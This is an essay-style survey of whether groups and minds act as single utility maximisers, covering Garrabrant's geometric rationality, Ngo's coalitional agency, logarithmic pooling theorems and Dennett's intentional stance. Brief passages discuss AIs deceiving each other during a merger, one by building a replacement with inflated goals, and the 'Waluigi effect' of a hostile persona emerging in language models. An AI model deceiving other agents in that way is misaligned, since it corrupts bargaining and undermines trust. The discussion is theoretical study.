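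A representative consumer can also be misleading about what is good for people. The economist Alan Kirman gave an example in which the representative consumer disagrees with every actual person in the economy.

This is consistent with the frontier argument. Under standard assumptions, a market in equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, so its outcome maximises some weighted sum of the traders' utilities. But the weights depend on the traders' wealth, which is the hidden variable in Wentworth's description of a market, and prices affect that wealth. If wheat becomes more expensive, wheat farmers can buy more, and their preferences count for more in what the economy produces.

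The conditions under which a group acts as one utility maximiser are therefore as follows:

| Members of the group | What the group must do | Is it one expected utility maximiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Same beliefs, same patience | Avoid waste under an enforceable policy | Yes, with fixed weights |
| Known only by their rankings | Rank options by Arrow's conditions | No, unless there is a dictator |
| Different beliefs and utilities | Follow every unanimous preference, with one set of probabilities | No, apart from dictatorship and special cases |
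| Different beliefs and utilities | Follow unanimity only where members agree on the probabilities | Yes, with averaged beliefs |
| Different beliefs and utilities | Choose a Pareto-optimal policy before seeing the evidence | Only in an enlarged set of worlds, with weights that follow the members' forecasts |
| Different discount factors | Rank future options in the same way at every date | Not over time, because it abandons its plans |
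| Different discount factors | Stick to one plan from a fixed start | Yes, but its utility function depends on the date |
| Consumers who all divide an extra dollar in the same way | Trade in a market | It buys goods as one utility maximiser would |
| Consumers who divide an extra dollar differently | Trade in a market | Generally not, because the weights change with prices and wealth |

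## The view that a fair coalition should break the independence axiom

Harsanyi's theorem represents a group as a single utility maximiser only if the group obeys the independence axiom. In a 2022 series of essays, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant argued that neither a group that cares about fairness nor a person with competing aims should obey it. He calls his alternative geometric rationality.

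Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to share, each one's utility is the number of dollars they get, and they choose the split with the highest weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice has more weight, the sum is highest when she gets everything, and if Bob has more weight, it is highest when he does. With equal weights, every split has the same sum. So no weights make an even split better than both extremes, though it is what most couples would want. Multiplying the utilities instead favors the even split, which scores 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a split of $90 and $10 scores 900 and giving everything to one of them scores 0.

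### Multiplying expected utilities

Garrabrant's definition starts with the parts of an agent. Each part has a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a lottery L, one first works out each part's expected utility and then takes the weighted geometric mean:

G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ.

Under Garrabrant's working definition, the agent is geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by G. An ordinary expected utility maximiser is the special case in which one part has all the weight. With two parts of equal weight, G is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so ranking lotteries by the product gives the same order.

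If the agent instead multiplied the utilities of each outcome before averaging over the chances, the product would be another utility function, and the agent would obey independence.

The mathematician John Nash had proposed much the same rule for bargaining. Each party has a fallback if talks fail, and Nash's solution is the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Zero on each scale therefore represents having no deal. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the size of his units doesn't affect which agreement is chosen. The same is true of Alice's units, so they can bargain without deciding how many of her units equal one of his.

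### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. He tells the story without figures, but these fit it:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| California | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

If the only options are Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California that he has an 80% chance of getting. They will move there if he gets it, but they must also decide where to live if he doesn't.

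| Policy | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.246 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. But when it has an 80% chance of California, it prefers Atlanta to Boston as the fallback for the remaining 20%, which violates the independence axiom.

The preference flips because the product responds to proportional changes. Without California, moving from Boston to Atlanta doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's by 80%. When California is likely, the same change of fallback raises Alice's expected utility by 20% and lowers Bob's by only about 9%. Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California exceeds one in three.

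The couple breaks independence in a second way. Suppose California is unavailable, and they draw lots with a 1-in-8 chance of Atlanta and a 7-in-8 chance of Boston. Alice's expected utility is 0.28125 and Bob's is 0.45, for a product of about 0.1266. This is slightly higher than the product for Boston for certain, and it is the highest they can get. An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its prizes, but this couple does, because the lottery gives Alice a share of the decision.

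These results depend on the zero point, which is what each person would get from living alone. Suppose Alice would get 0.2 from living alone, while Bob would still get 0. Her gains are then 0.3 from Atlanta and 0.05 from Boston, and the products are 0.03 and 0.025, so Atlanta beats Boston even without California. Under Nash's rule, the couple don't have to agree on how to compare their units of utility, but they may still disagree about what would happen if they separated.

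### One person with two aims

Garrabrant used a couple because it makes the wish for fairness easy to understand, but he thinks it also makes sense for one person to be fair to their different kinds of preference. One critic objected that Bob would still want to move to Boston if the job fell through. Garrabrant replied that he meant the couple's preferences, not Bob's, and asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if a couple can't. The critic answered that group decision rules don't behave like preferences.

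He imagines someone who gives a weight of 2/3 to saving the world and 1/3 to playing video games. If p is the share of time spent saving the world, the weighted sum (2/3)p + (1/3)(1−p) is highest at p = 1, so a person who maximizes it never plays. The weighted geometric mean, p^(2/3) × (1−p)^(1/3), is highest at p = 2/3, so maximizing it gives each aim time in proportion to its weight.

The wish to save the world might then be better served by a different agreement. Suppose the person could turn out to be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour of work does one unit of good in the first, two in the second, and so on up to five. If satisfying the wish to play depends only on the total amount of play across all five, the best policy is to play all the time in the first two and never in the other three.

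Garrabrant doubts that the wish to play is like this. Someone stuck at work in the fifth world gets no fun from the thought of playing in the first. He therefore splits the wish into five parts, one for each world, with a weight of 1/15 each. The best shares of time to spend on work in the first through fifth worlds are then 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The person still works more where work does more good, but plays at least a fifth of the time in every world.

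So the answer depends on how one counts the parts, and there may be no fact about a person's mind that settles this. The zero point is also harder to find for a person than for a couple, because a couple can separate, while it isn't clear what "no deal" would mean for two aims in one person.

### Keeping to the policy

The usual objection to breaking independence is the money pump. Alice and Bob choose the policy with Atlanta as the fallback, and then the job falls through. A trader offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will accept, and so pay for a policy they could have had for free.

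Garrabrant answers that they don't want to switch. The chance of California was part of what Bob got from the bargain, and it was worth having even though it wasn't realized. An agent that keeps following the policy it would have chosen before it learned the facts is called *updateless*. In a later comment, Garrabrant argued that every argument he knew for utility functions assumes instead that after an observation, an agent stops caring about the worlds where things went differently.

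As *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) explains, the economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must obey independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. To break independence, Alice and Bob therefore have to give up one of these properties. They still carry out their plans, but their choices depend on more than what is still possible, an approach the philosopher Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*.

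The couple needs resolve as well as foresight. If they knew that they would give in and choose Boston, they would pay a lawyer to bind them to Atlanta, while a resolute couple would get the same result for free. In the comments on the post, Elliott Thornley pointed out that this counts as a money pump under the usual definition, and the author accepted the correction.

Thornley also cited Johan Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice, which poses a dilemma. If the couple still prefers Boston when the job falls through, moving to Atlanta goes against its preferences, and if it has come to prefer Atlanta, it has changed its preferences instead of defending them. The post's author replied that an agent's preference can be for a whole plan, in which case the preference never changes. This reply seems right for a couple. Bob would still be happier in Boston, but the couple's preference between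 the cities depends entirely on how it weighs Bob against Alice, and that weighing can take into account what Bob might have had. The reply is less convincing for a single person who, on the day, simply thinks Boston is better.

Garrabrant assumes that Bob can't simply compensate Alice, which is why he chose a decision as big as where to live. If Bob could make her better off by one unit for every unit he gave up, they could keep Boston as the fallback, with Bob transferring 0.06 to Alice on average. She would then have 0.31 and he would have 0.84, which is better for both than 0.30 and 0.82. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can do this should maximise a sum.

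Even if dropping independence is safe, an agent still needs a reason to drop it. *On The Independence Axiom* gives two reasons that seem weaker than fairness. One is that a large common prize acts as a safety net, which lets a person take more risk elsewhere. But in these lotteries a person gets either the common prize or the risky option, never both, so the prize can't make up for a loss.

The other reason concerns repeated bets. A bet that adds 50% to your wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails raises your expected wealth by 5% a round, but one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The post recommends judging such bets by long-run growth. A commenter replied that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth also refuses this bet, and obeys independence. The author answered that the two rules differ when gains add up instead of multiplying. However, that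 makes it hard to see how the growth rule would compare bets of different kinds.

### Whether the couple really breaks the axiom

Perhaps "Atlanta after a good chance of California" and "Atlanta with no such chance" are different outcomes. If so, one utility function can rank the first above Boston and the second below it, and the couple obeys independence. Thornley defends Allais's subjects in the same way, arguing that getting nothing is worse if you turned down a sure thing and are disappointed. *On The Independence Axiom* raises the familiar objection that with enough redescription, no behaviour could violate the axiom.

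Some redescriptions are fair. If Alice would resent giving way every time, a sensible description of the outcome should include her resentment. But the couple's rule makes Atlanta the better fallback when California has an 80% chance, and Boston the better one when it has a 20% chance. To fit that rule, the description would also have to record the odds of a job that Bob never got, even if neither of them felt anything about it. One commenter proposed testing whether disappointment explains the choices of Allais's subjects by letting people choose between lotteries whose results they would never learn. If people still made the same choices, disappointment couldn't be the reason. Thornley knew of no such study.

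Other critics say that Harsanyi's theorem has already fixed the answer as a weighted sum, but it assumes the very axiom that Garrabrant rejects.

The frontier argument is harder to answer, because it doesn't assume independence. The couple's policy is Pareto-optimal, so it must maximise some weighted sum. The weights are 1/0.30 for Alice and 1/0.82 for Bob, because dividing by what each already expects turns a proportional gain into an ordinary one:

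U = (Alice's utility)/0.30 + (Bob's utility)/0.82.

This gives California 2.05, Atlanta 1.79 and Boston 1.44. An ordinary maximiser with this function would go to California if it could and to Atlanta otherwise, as the couple does. On the new scales each partner expects 1, and no policy gives them a total above 2. The couple's policy therefore achieves the highest total, as a utilitarian would want, and gives as much as possible to whoever has less, as an egalitarian would want. Garrabrant regards this agreement as a point in favour of Nash's rule.

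Once the weights are set, the couple looks like one expected utility maximiser. As another commenter on the 2026 post said, an updateless agent still obeys independence when it chooses a policy. But the weights come from the bargain, so they change with the options. With California on offer, Alice's weight is about 2.7 times Bob's. Without it, the weights at the best lottery are 1/0.28125 for Alice and 1/0.45 for Bob, so hers is only 1.6 times his. At that ratio Atlanta and Boston tie, so every lottery between them has the same weighted sum, yet the couple prefers a 1-in-8 chance of Atlanta to any other. Each problem has a utility function that fits it, but no single function fits the couple's preferences in both.

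Abram Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, uses the fact that a bargain can look like a single maximiser. He imagines an AI that gives even odds to two hypotheses, that humans value puppies and that they value rainbows, and that will soon learn which is true. Under each hypothesis, value also depends on what the AI would have done had the other been true. A world filled with rainbows is worth 100 on the rainbow hypothesis, and one filled with puppies is worth 90 on the puppy hypothesis. Making what people value in each case has an expected utility of 95, but making rainbows in both cases has 100, so an updateless maximiser would make rainbows even after learning that people love puppies.

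Demski lets the hypotheses bargain, and the fallback is what the AI would do if it acted on its new knowledge. Each hypothesis must do at least as well as it would under the fallback, which rules out making rainbows everywhere. The resulting policy still maximises expected utility, but under a "fair" prior instead of the AI's actual prior. In this example the fair prior gives puppies a probability of about 53%, the point at which puppies and rainbows tie.

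Demski recommends this for an agent that is unsure what its true values are. If the agent's values really were half puppies and half rainbows, Demski would agree with making only rainbows, but Garrabrant would have that agent bargain too. Demski also points out a flaw in Nash's rule. If two parties want exactly opposite things, no deal can benefit both, so the product of gains is always zero. The rule then gives no reason to make even a change that would help everyone else and leave those two unaffected.

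### When new options appear

Suppose the job falls through and a friend then offers Alice and Bob a house in Denver, which neither had considered. It is worth 0.3 to Alice and 0.45 to Bob. If they bargain again, they choose Denver, which has the highest product, 0.135. If they keep their old weights, Denver scores 0.3/0.30 + 0.45/0.82, or about 1.55, and they still choose Atlanta, which scores 1.79, so Bob would like to bargain again but Alice would not.

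Garrabrant suggests that a couple who had not discussed a fallback before the job disappeared should ask what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it earlier, and he would hold them to that. Here this also favours Atlanta, since a policy with Denver as the fallback would have scored 0.26 × 0.89, or about 0.231, against 0.246 with Atlanta. But Bob could ask why they shouldn't go back further, to before either of them knew whose dream job would come up, when they might have agreed to something different.

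Bargaining afresh every time is wasteful, however. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two choices the couple faces. In one, Alice's favourite option gives her 1 and Bob 0.2. In the other, Bob's favourite gives him 1 and Alice 0.2. Both times they can instead compromise on 0.5 each. Taken separately, the compromise wins both times, by 0.25 to 0.2. But if they agree before the toss that whoever has a favourite gets it, each expects 0.6. (Drawing lots within each choice brings them only to about 0.53.)

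If a couple could foresee every option and bargain once, they would have fixed weights, and one global utility function would fit all their later choices, apart from how they break ties. They would have no such function if they reopened the bargain whenever something new turned up. Richard Ngo, drawing on Garrabrant's argument, thinks real agents can't consider every possibility in advance.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a compromise. An agent that never changes its probabilities does well in problems it foresaw, but in some senses it doesn't learn. An open-minded agent may revise some of its probabilities without fully updating on everything it observes. For Alice and Bob, this might mean reopening the bargain for a city they had never thought of, but not for a job offer they knew might fail. Demski meant his bargaining method to make the idea concrete, but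 it starts from a list of hypotheses and provides no way to handle a possibility that was never on the list.

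## The view that agents are made of agents at every scale

Alice and Bob are a couple, but each of them may also be a coalition, and so may the members of those coalitions. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave an early version of this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the prologue, he sets out to explain how intelligence can come from many small parts, none of which can think.

Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the idea to a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built in the late 1960s to copy structures made of children's blocks. No single method worked well even for seeing the blocks, so they combined hundreds of small programs for moving, looking and grasping. Minsky called such small parts agents, and groups of them agencies. An agency looks like a single agent to anyone who ignores its parts.

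The parts can disagree. In the book's section on *Conflict*, a child's mind contains a Builder and a Wrecker, which tries to knock things down. When there is nothing to smash, Wrecker may put Builder to work, and the two may then disagree about when the tower is tall enough. According to Minsky's *Glossary of Terms*, the longer a conflict between agents lasts, the weaker the agent above them becomes against its own rivals. So if Builder and Wrecker can't agree, the child's wish to play may lose out to hunger.

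Singh warns against thinking of these parts as little people, because each is as specialised as a subroutine. Minsky wasn't looking for one principle to explain them all. More recent theorists keep his idea that agents contain other agents, but they want a single mathematical theory that covers goals in a mind, people in a firm and firms in an economy.

### What such a theory would have to do

Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), written as a conversation with the language model Claude, argues for seeking a formal theory of agents made of other agents. Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps to predict it, a test he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A corporation often passes this test, unlike a random crowd. The group needn't be a stronger agent than its members. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which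 has only a little agency.

Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict and cooperation, but few suspected that the same mathematics could apply to them all. He wants a similarly general theory for agents made of agents. In his view, the whole must be the same kind of object as its parts, so that the theory applies again one level up. A theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" fails this requirement, because a contract can't vote in the next round. The objects must also have something like beliefs and goals, and the theory must be able to express conflict between levels, such as a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal, or a whole that gains power as its parts lose it.

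Harsanyi's weighted sum meets the first requirement because it combines several utility functions into one. It handles conflict less well, since it can describe a group overruling a member, but not a member resisting or a group trying to change what its members want. Kulveit also hopes for a theory that could define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He thinks some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives, and he would rather have desires that trust the whole.

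A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue offered a toy model of when several agents count as one. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. A choice counts as intended if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. If both players choose heads, we can describe the pair as wanting two heads. If both toss, each may intend to, perhaps because a player who wants the coins to match thinks the opponent would foresee and counter any fixed choice. But the pair can't jointly intend it, because the result is an even lottery over four outcomes, and no expected utility maximiser would strictly prefer that lottery to every one of those outcomes.

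So two agents don't automatically form a third agent. But the model depends on the assumption that a collective agent must maximise expected utility. By that standard, the couple who preferred to draw lots between Atlanta and Boston wouldn't count as a collective agent either.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Richard Ngo's coalitional agency, which he set out at length in March 2025, is the most developed proposal of this kind. It starts from Garrabrant's problem of sharing $100. Suppose Alice and Bob want cake instead, and each values the tenth slice as much as the first. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities again gives everything to whoever has more weight. If their weights are equal, Bob gets all the cake if his slices are even a penny cheaper.

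Ngo also concludes from this that once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing in the new agent protects Alice's interests as hers. They can't add a concern for fairness, because the sum can't represent one. They could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would then have good reason to back out.

One commenter thought this misjudged people who value every slice equally. Such people should welcome a gamble that gives them slightly more than twice as much cake half the time. Suppose the couple has $12, and chance decides whose slices will cost $1 and whose will cost $2. If they divide the money evenly, each gets six slices or three, for an average of 4.5. If they spend it all on the person whose slices cost $1, each gets twelve slices or none, for an average of 6. An agent with equal weights would spend it all on that person, so both of them should be glad to build it.

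Ngo accepted the point but said it depends on ideal conditions. Alice and Bob each now have a reason to lie about what their cake costs, and whoever learns they will get no more cake has a reason to leave. If a friend of Alice's offers the couple cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, Bob's money starts going to her. The commenter seems right about what Alice and Bob should want if they can trust each other completely, but Ngo also seems right that such trust will be rare.

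Lying is a problem for any weighted sum, because the only general way to find out what someone wants is to ask. If Alice says that she values cake ten times as much as she does, she gets more of it. Ngo therefore expects agents that can't verify each other's honesty to prefer *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which each member does best by following the rules honestly. His example is the old method for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Alice protects herself by cutting the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and Bob by taking the one he prefers. (The method isn't perfect. If Alice knows that Bob only wants the cherry, she can cut him a thin slice with the cherry on it.)

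Other simple procedures include giving each member sole charge of one type of decision, picking a member at random to decide, voting between two options, and letting one member choose which other member to delegate to. These procedures still work when something unexpected comes up. Alice and Bob had no rule for the house in Denver because they had bargained over cities. If they had agreed that Alice chooses where they live and Bob chooses how they spend their savings, they would have known what to do.

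### Markets, auctions and votes

A bare procedure has no beliefs or goals, so it fails Kulveit's requirement that the whole be an agent like its parts. Ngo tries to fix this with ideas from *active inference*, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can change it or make the body act to bring it about. A prediction held too firmly to change works as a goal, and one can write an agent's goals as a probability distribution over outcomes, with the logarithm of each probability as the outcome's utility.

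Ngo thinks active inference lacks an account of goals that compete inside one agent. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. If we require a lot of consistency, the clusters will be small, such as someone's beliefs and desires about a single object, but with a looser requirement a cluster might be a whole ideology. He proposes a different mechanism for each kind of disagreement between subagents.

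For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Suppose one subagent thinks the chance of rain is 70% and the others think it is 50%. If the mind averages the two figures, the first subagent can bring the result to 70% by reporting 90%. In a market, a share that pays $1 if it rains would start at 50 cents. The subagent expects to make 20 cents on each share it buys at that price, so it profits by betting on what it believes. Subagents can also specialise in what they know best and make money by spotting inconsistencies in the prices.

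Actions need something else, because a plan works only if one subagent controls all of it. A subagent can profit from correctly predicting one step of a recipe, but nobody gets dinner unless the same plan directs the eyes, the hands and the stove. If the mind gave control to whichever subagent claimed the most for its plan, they would all exaggerate. Ngo suggests an auction in which subagents bid for control and the winner receives the reward that the plan brings. One that expects a reward of 10 will lose by bidding 12. (A commenter pointed out that it might still overbid now to mislead its rivals and gain later.)

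Subagents need to vote on values because a market can pay out only when an event settles the question, and no event will ever settle whether rest matters more than work. Ngo favours a rule from work on voting among moral views, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose two equal subagents each value their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Each expects 0.5 if they vote for their own favourites, but gets 0.7 if both vote for the compromise. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the result is random. However, a subagent may start with an extreme position to win bigger concessions.

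The market's prices can then serve as the whole agent's beliefs, and the probabilities from the vote as its goals. Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this. He cites Critch and Russell's rule, under which better forecasters gain influence, just as they gain money in a market. That is some evidence for the market, but it doesn't bear on the auction or the vote.

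It is harder to explain why the subagents would keep to any of these arrangements. *Coalitional agency* concedes that a later self may face great pressure to break a promise made by an earlier, more ignorant self. Ngo tentatively answers that someone who breaks faith with their past self can't expect their future self to keep faith with them. This gives a person some reason to honor earlier commitments, though a weaker one than a court would provide. His follow-up, *Well foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, describes an agent as coherent to the extent that its subagents can act as a working coalition even when they disagree. A person who settles an inner conflict and sticks to the decision counts as coherent, whether or not one utility function fits all of their choices.

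### Whether the parts would simply merge

Another commenter used the frontier argument against Ngo. Two AIs that merge should want a Pareto-optimal result, so they should build an ordinary expected utility maximiser, perhaps after tossing a coin to decide which one.

Ngo replied that the frontier may be unreachable. A married couple leaves some decisions to each partner, and if they can't always consult, their decisions will sometimes clash. They could avoid this by letting one partner decide everything and trusting that partner to weigh the other's interests fairly, but few people would trust a partner that far. Countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for a similar reason.

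AIs might not need trust if they can inspect each other. A commenter described *secure joint construction*, a way for one AI to prove to another what program it runs. The two AIs supervise the building of a replacement for the first and check that it runs that program. The first AI then gives the replacement its resources and shuts down. Ngo thinks this solves the problem only for AIs whose programs contain an explicit utility function, because the two functions can then be merged. If an AI's goals are somewhere in a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other AI can read every number in the network and still not know which goals to merge with its own.

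Inspection doesn't prevent every kind of cheating either. An AI could falsely claim that it gets very angry without cake, then have its replacement built to really get that angry. The replacement would have a stronger case for getting the cake and would pass any test of sincerity. The commenter suggested that the AIs could bargain over their original goals, using records of how they were trained. Ngo doubted that they could find out what those goals were, because AIs that are better at detecting lies will also face better liars. The reply was that AIs might learn to reveal their workings if the other side does the same. Similarly, during the Cold War, each superpower knowingly left some of the other's spies in place, because a spy could report that no attack was under way.

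Ngo granted that agents merge more easily when their goals are simple and visible. Companies that aim roughly at shareholder value can buy one another, and royal marriages united kingdoms whose peoples would have found it much harder to agree. The commenter worried that this could push people and AIs to simplify their values before they understand them. Ngo's concession also suggests that the two sides are describing different kinds of agents. Two programs with readable utility functions may well merge into one maximiser, while two people, or two neural networks, are more likely to end up with something like a constitution.

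### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove theorems about a simpler kind of composite agent. As in active inference, an agent is a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite list of outcomes, and its utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). They choose the logarithm because developers train language models to give actual text the highest possible log probability. To combine several agents, one averages their utilities with weights βᵢ that add up to 1 and turns the result back into probabilities:

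P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is *logarithmic pooling*, the same geometric averaging that Dietrich recommends for beliefs. Since distributions go in and a distribution comes out, it meets Kulveit's first requirement. If we replace a member with a group that pools to the same distribution, and share out its weight, the whole doesn't change.

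A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Suppose a person has two equally weighted parts that differ on how to spend an evening. One is drawn to the opera and the other to football, but both give most of their probability to dinner.

| | Opera | Football | Dinner | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera lover alone | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.5999 | −0.674 |
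| Football fan alone | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.5999 | −0.674 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.979 | −0.605 (each) |
| Linear pool | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −2.332 (each) |
| Dinner for certain | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.511 (each) |

For opera, the logarithmic pool takes the square root of 0.4 × 0.0001, which is about 0.006. Football gets the same value, and dinner gets 0.5999. Dividing each value by their total, about 0.613, gives the probabilities in the table. Opera and football each get a probability of only 0.0001 from one of the parts, so nearly all the pooled probability moves to dinner, and both parts' scores rise from −0.674 to −0.605.

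*Linear pooling* averages the probabilities themselves, which amounts to picking one part at random and letting it decide. Half the time the opera lover decides and scores −0.674. The other half, the football fan decides and the opera lover scores about −3.99, so the opera lover's average is −2.332. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming another. This is a problem for the voting rule that Ngo had proposed a year earlier, which also picks a favourite at random. Under that rule, all the members can gain only through the compromises they make before they vote.

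With only two outcomes, even logarithmic pooling fails. Let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the first outcome, and x the pool's probability. The member's gain is then

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)),

which is positive only if the pool leans further than the member does towards the outcome the member already favours. But the pool of two members always lies between them. If they start at 0.6 and 0.8, it is about 0.71, so the first gains and the second loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. A third outcome makes mutual gain possible because it gives them something to agree on. For any number of members, and any weights that don't give everything to one of them, some set of distributions benefits everyone. Other sets can't do so under any weights.

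### Whether a log score is welfare

The last row of the table casts doubt on what these gains mean. The opera lover would score even higher, at −0.511, by ignoring the football fan and becoming certain of dinner. In general, an agent's expected log score is highest when the outcome it considers most likely is certain. Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain equals its own uncertainty, minus the pool's uncertainty, minus a measure of how far the pool's probabilities differ from the member's. That measure is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool is less uncertain than the member.

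The opera lover's chance of going to the opera has fallen from 40% to 1%, which is an improvement under the theory. If it wanted to go 40% of the time, the union has harmed it. If its probabilities instead show how strongly it wants each outcome, it should have chosen dinner every time and didn't need a partner. The log score makes more sense when it is used, as usual, to judge forecasts, because the forecaster chooses the probabilities while the world stays fixed, so the best policy is to report one's real beliefs. In this theory, the probabilities inside the logarithm are fixed and the world changes to fit them, which rewards certainty instead of accuracy. The theorems hold either way, but they show when a group is more decisive than its members in a direction they all favour, which is only one way for members to benefit from a group.

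Another theorem shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents. We can choose all but one of the subagents freely, then choose the last so that the pool matches the distribution. For example, a fair coin is the pool of one subagent that gives heads 90% and another that gives tails 90%, and 99% would work just as well. Nobody would conclude from this that a coin contains two agents. We therefore learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it can be divided into subagents, or from the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour.

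Requiring every member to gain is more informative. A fair coin or die fails this test because no distribution over the same outcomes is more uncertain. If a distribution passes, all sufficiently similar ones do too. But passing doesn't show that the parts exist, and Lee and colleagues say that their subagents need not match any circuit or persona inside a real network.

An agent can also benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Suppose the opera lover is itself a pool of two equal parts, an enthusiast that gives opera 90% and dinner about 10%, and a moderate that gives dinner about 95%. Joining with the football fan raises the opera lover's score, but the enthusiast's falls from about −0.33 to −2.35. Lee and colleagues prove that such cases exist. Kulveit wanted a theory to express this conflict between levels, but the model can't describe how the enthusiast might respond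 to it.

The paper also applies the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make it easier to bring out an opposite, hostile character. If training gives more weight to a helpful subagent but the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, then either subagents that oppose the helpful one must gain weight or subagents that resemble it must lose some, to offset the change. Lee and colleagues consider the case where there is only one opponent and no other subagent loses weight, and conclude that the opponent must gain weight. But the weights always add up to 1, so the opponent would have to lose weight, and the model's behaviour couldn't stay the same. The general result still holds, but it doesn't make a hostile counterpart inevitable.

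### Whether one theory fits every scale

Some of Ngo's commenters doubt that agents at different scales are similar enough to share a theory. An animal's organs live or die together, so evolution strongly favours cooperation among them, but the people in a village can prosper at each other's expense. Groups small enough for everyone to know everyone also work differently from groups that need a bureaucracy. On this view, the single organism is a special level, and a theory that treats all levels alike will not explain why.

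Another commenter thinks selection could explain a good deal by itself. A company can plan ten years ahead if nothing could bankrupt it sooner, and ants cooperate within a colony because they survive or fail as a colony. But selection wouldn't explain how millions of people build a country and send rockets to the moon. To explain that, we would need to know how intelligent creatures extend their values beyond the groups in which they evolved. The same mathematics could still apply at every scale, but it might predict little without facts specific to each scale.

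Another criticism is that some agents have no subagents. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed rule, and no part of it has a different goal from the rest. Ngo agrees that the division into subagents must stop somewhere. At the lowest level he expects parts with very narrow tasks, such as one whose utility is 1 if the hand picks up a cup within the next second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. So the theory, which is meant to replace large utility maximisers, still contains small ones. At higher levels, he thinks a mind needs a coalition because its parts don't share all their concepts. For example, a planner may devise a scheme that no other part can understand, and a part with only a rule of thumb should still be able to object that such schemes usually fail.

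The same critic points to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that looks and behaves like a single jellyfish. The better a coalition works, the less we need to know about its members to predict what it will do. Ngo accepts this for extremely capable agents. He expects coalitions and ideal maximisers to become alike once an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as the best programs plan in chess, but he thinks even a superintelligent AI could fall well short of that. If he is right, the coalition is the better model for any agent we are likely to meet soon. However, nobody has yet used it to predict something that a model with a single utility function would get wrong.

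Finally, an agent may behave like a coalition without being one. A single person could consult several friends and do whatever they would jointly endorse. An observer would see the choices of a group, though only one agent was making them. Ngo answered that one could raise the same objection about companies, since their employees could in principle sign separate contracts with one another. One personnel policy is far easier to talk about than thousands of contracts, and people who thought only about the contracts would miss the struggles over what the policy should be. That is a good reason to describe some agents as coalitions, but saying that the description is useful is a weaker claim than saying that every agent is made of other agents.

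## The view that agency depends on the level of description

If we call something an agent because the description is useful, we need to know when such a description is wrong. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gave the best-known answer. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its materials. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. If someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

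For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way. He excludes a lectern that stays where it is, as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there, because we already knew it would stay put and the beliefs and desires give us no new predictions. The twitching creature, with its utility function for exactly those twitches, fails for the same reason. Assuming that a chess program wants to win does help us predict its moves. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and someone who makes this assumption can ignore the rest.

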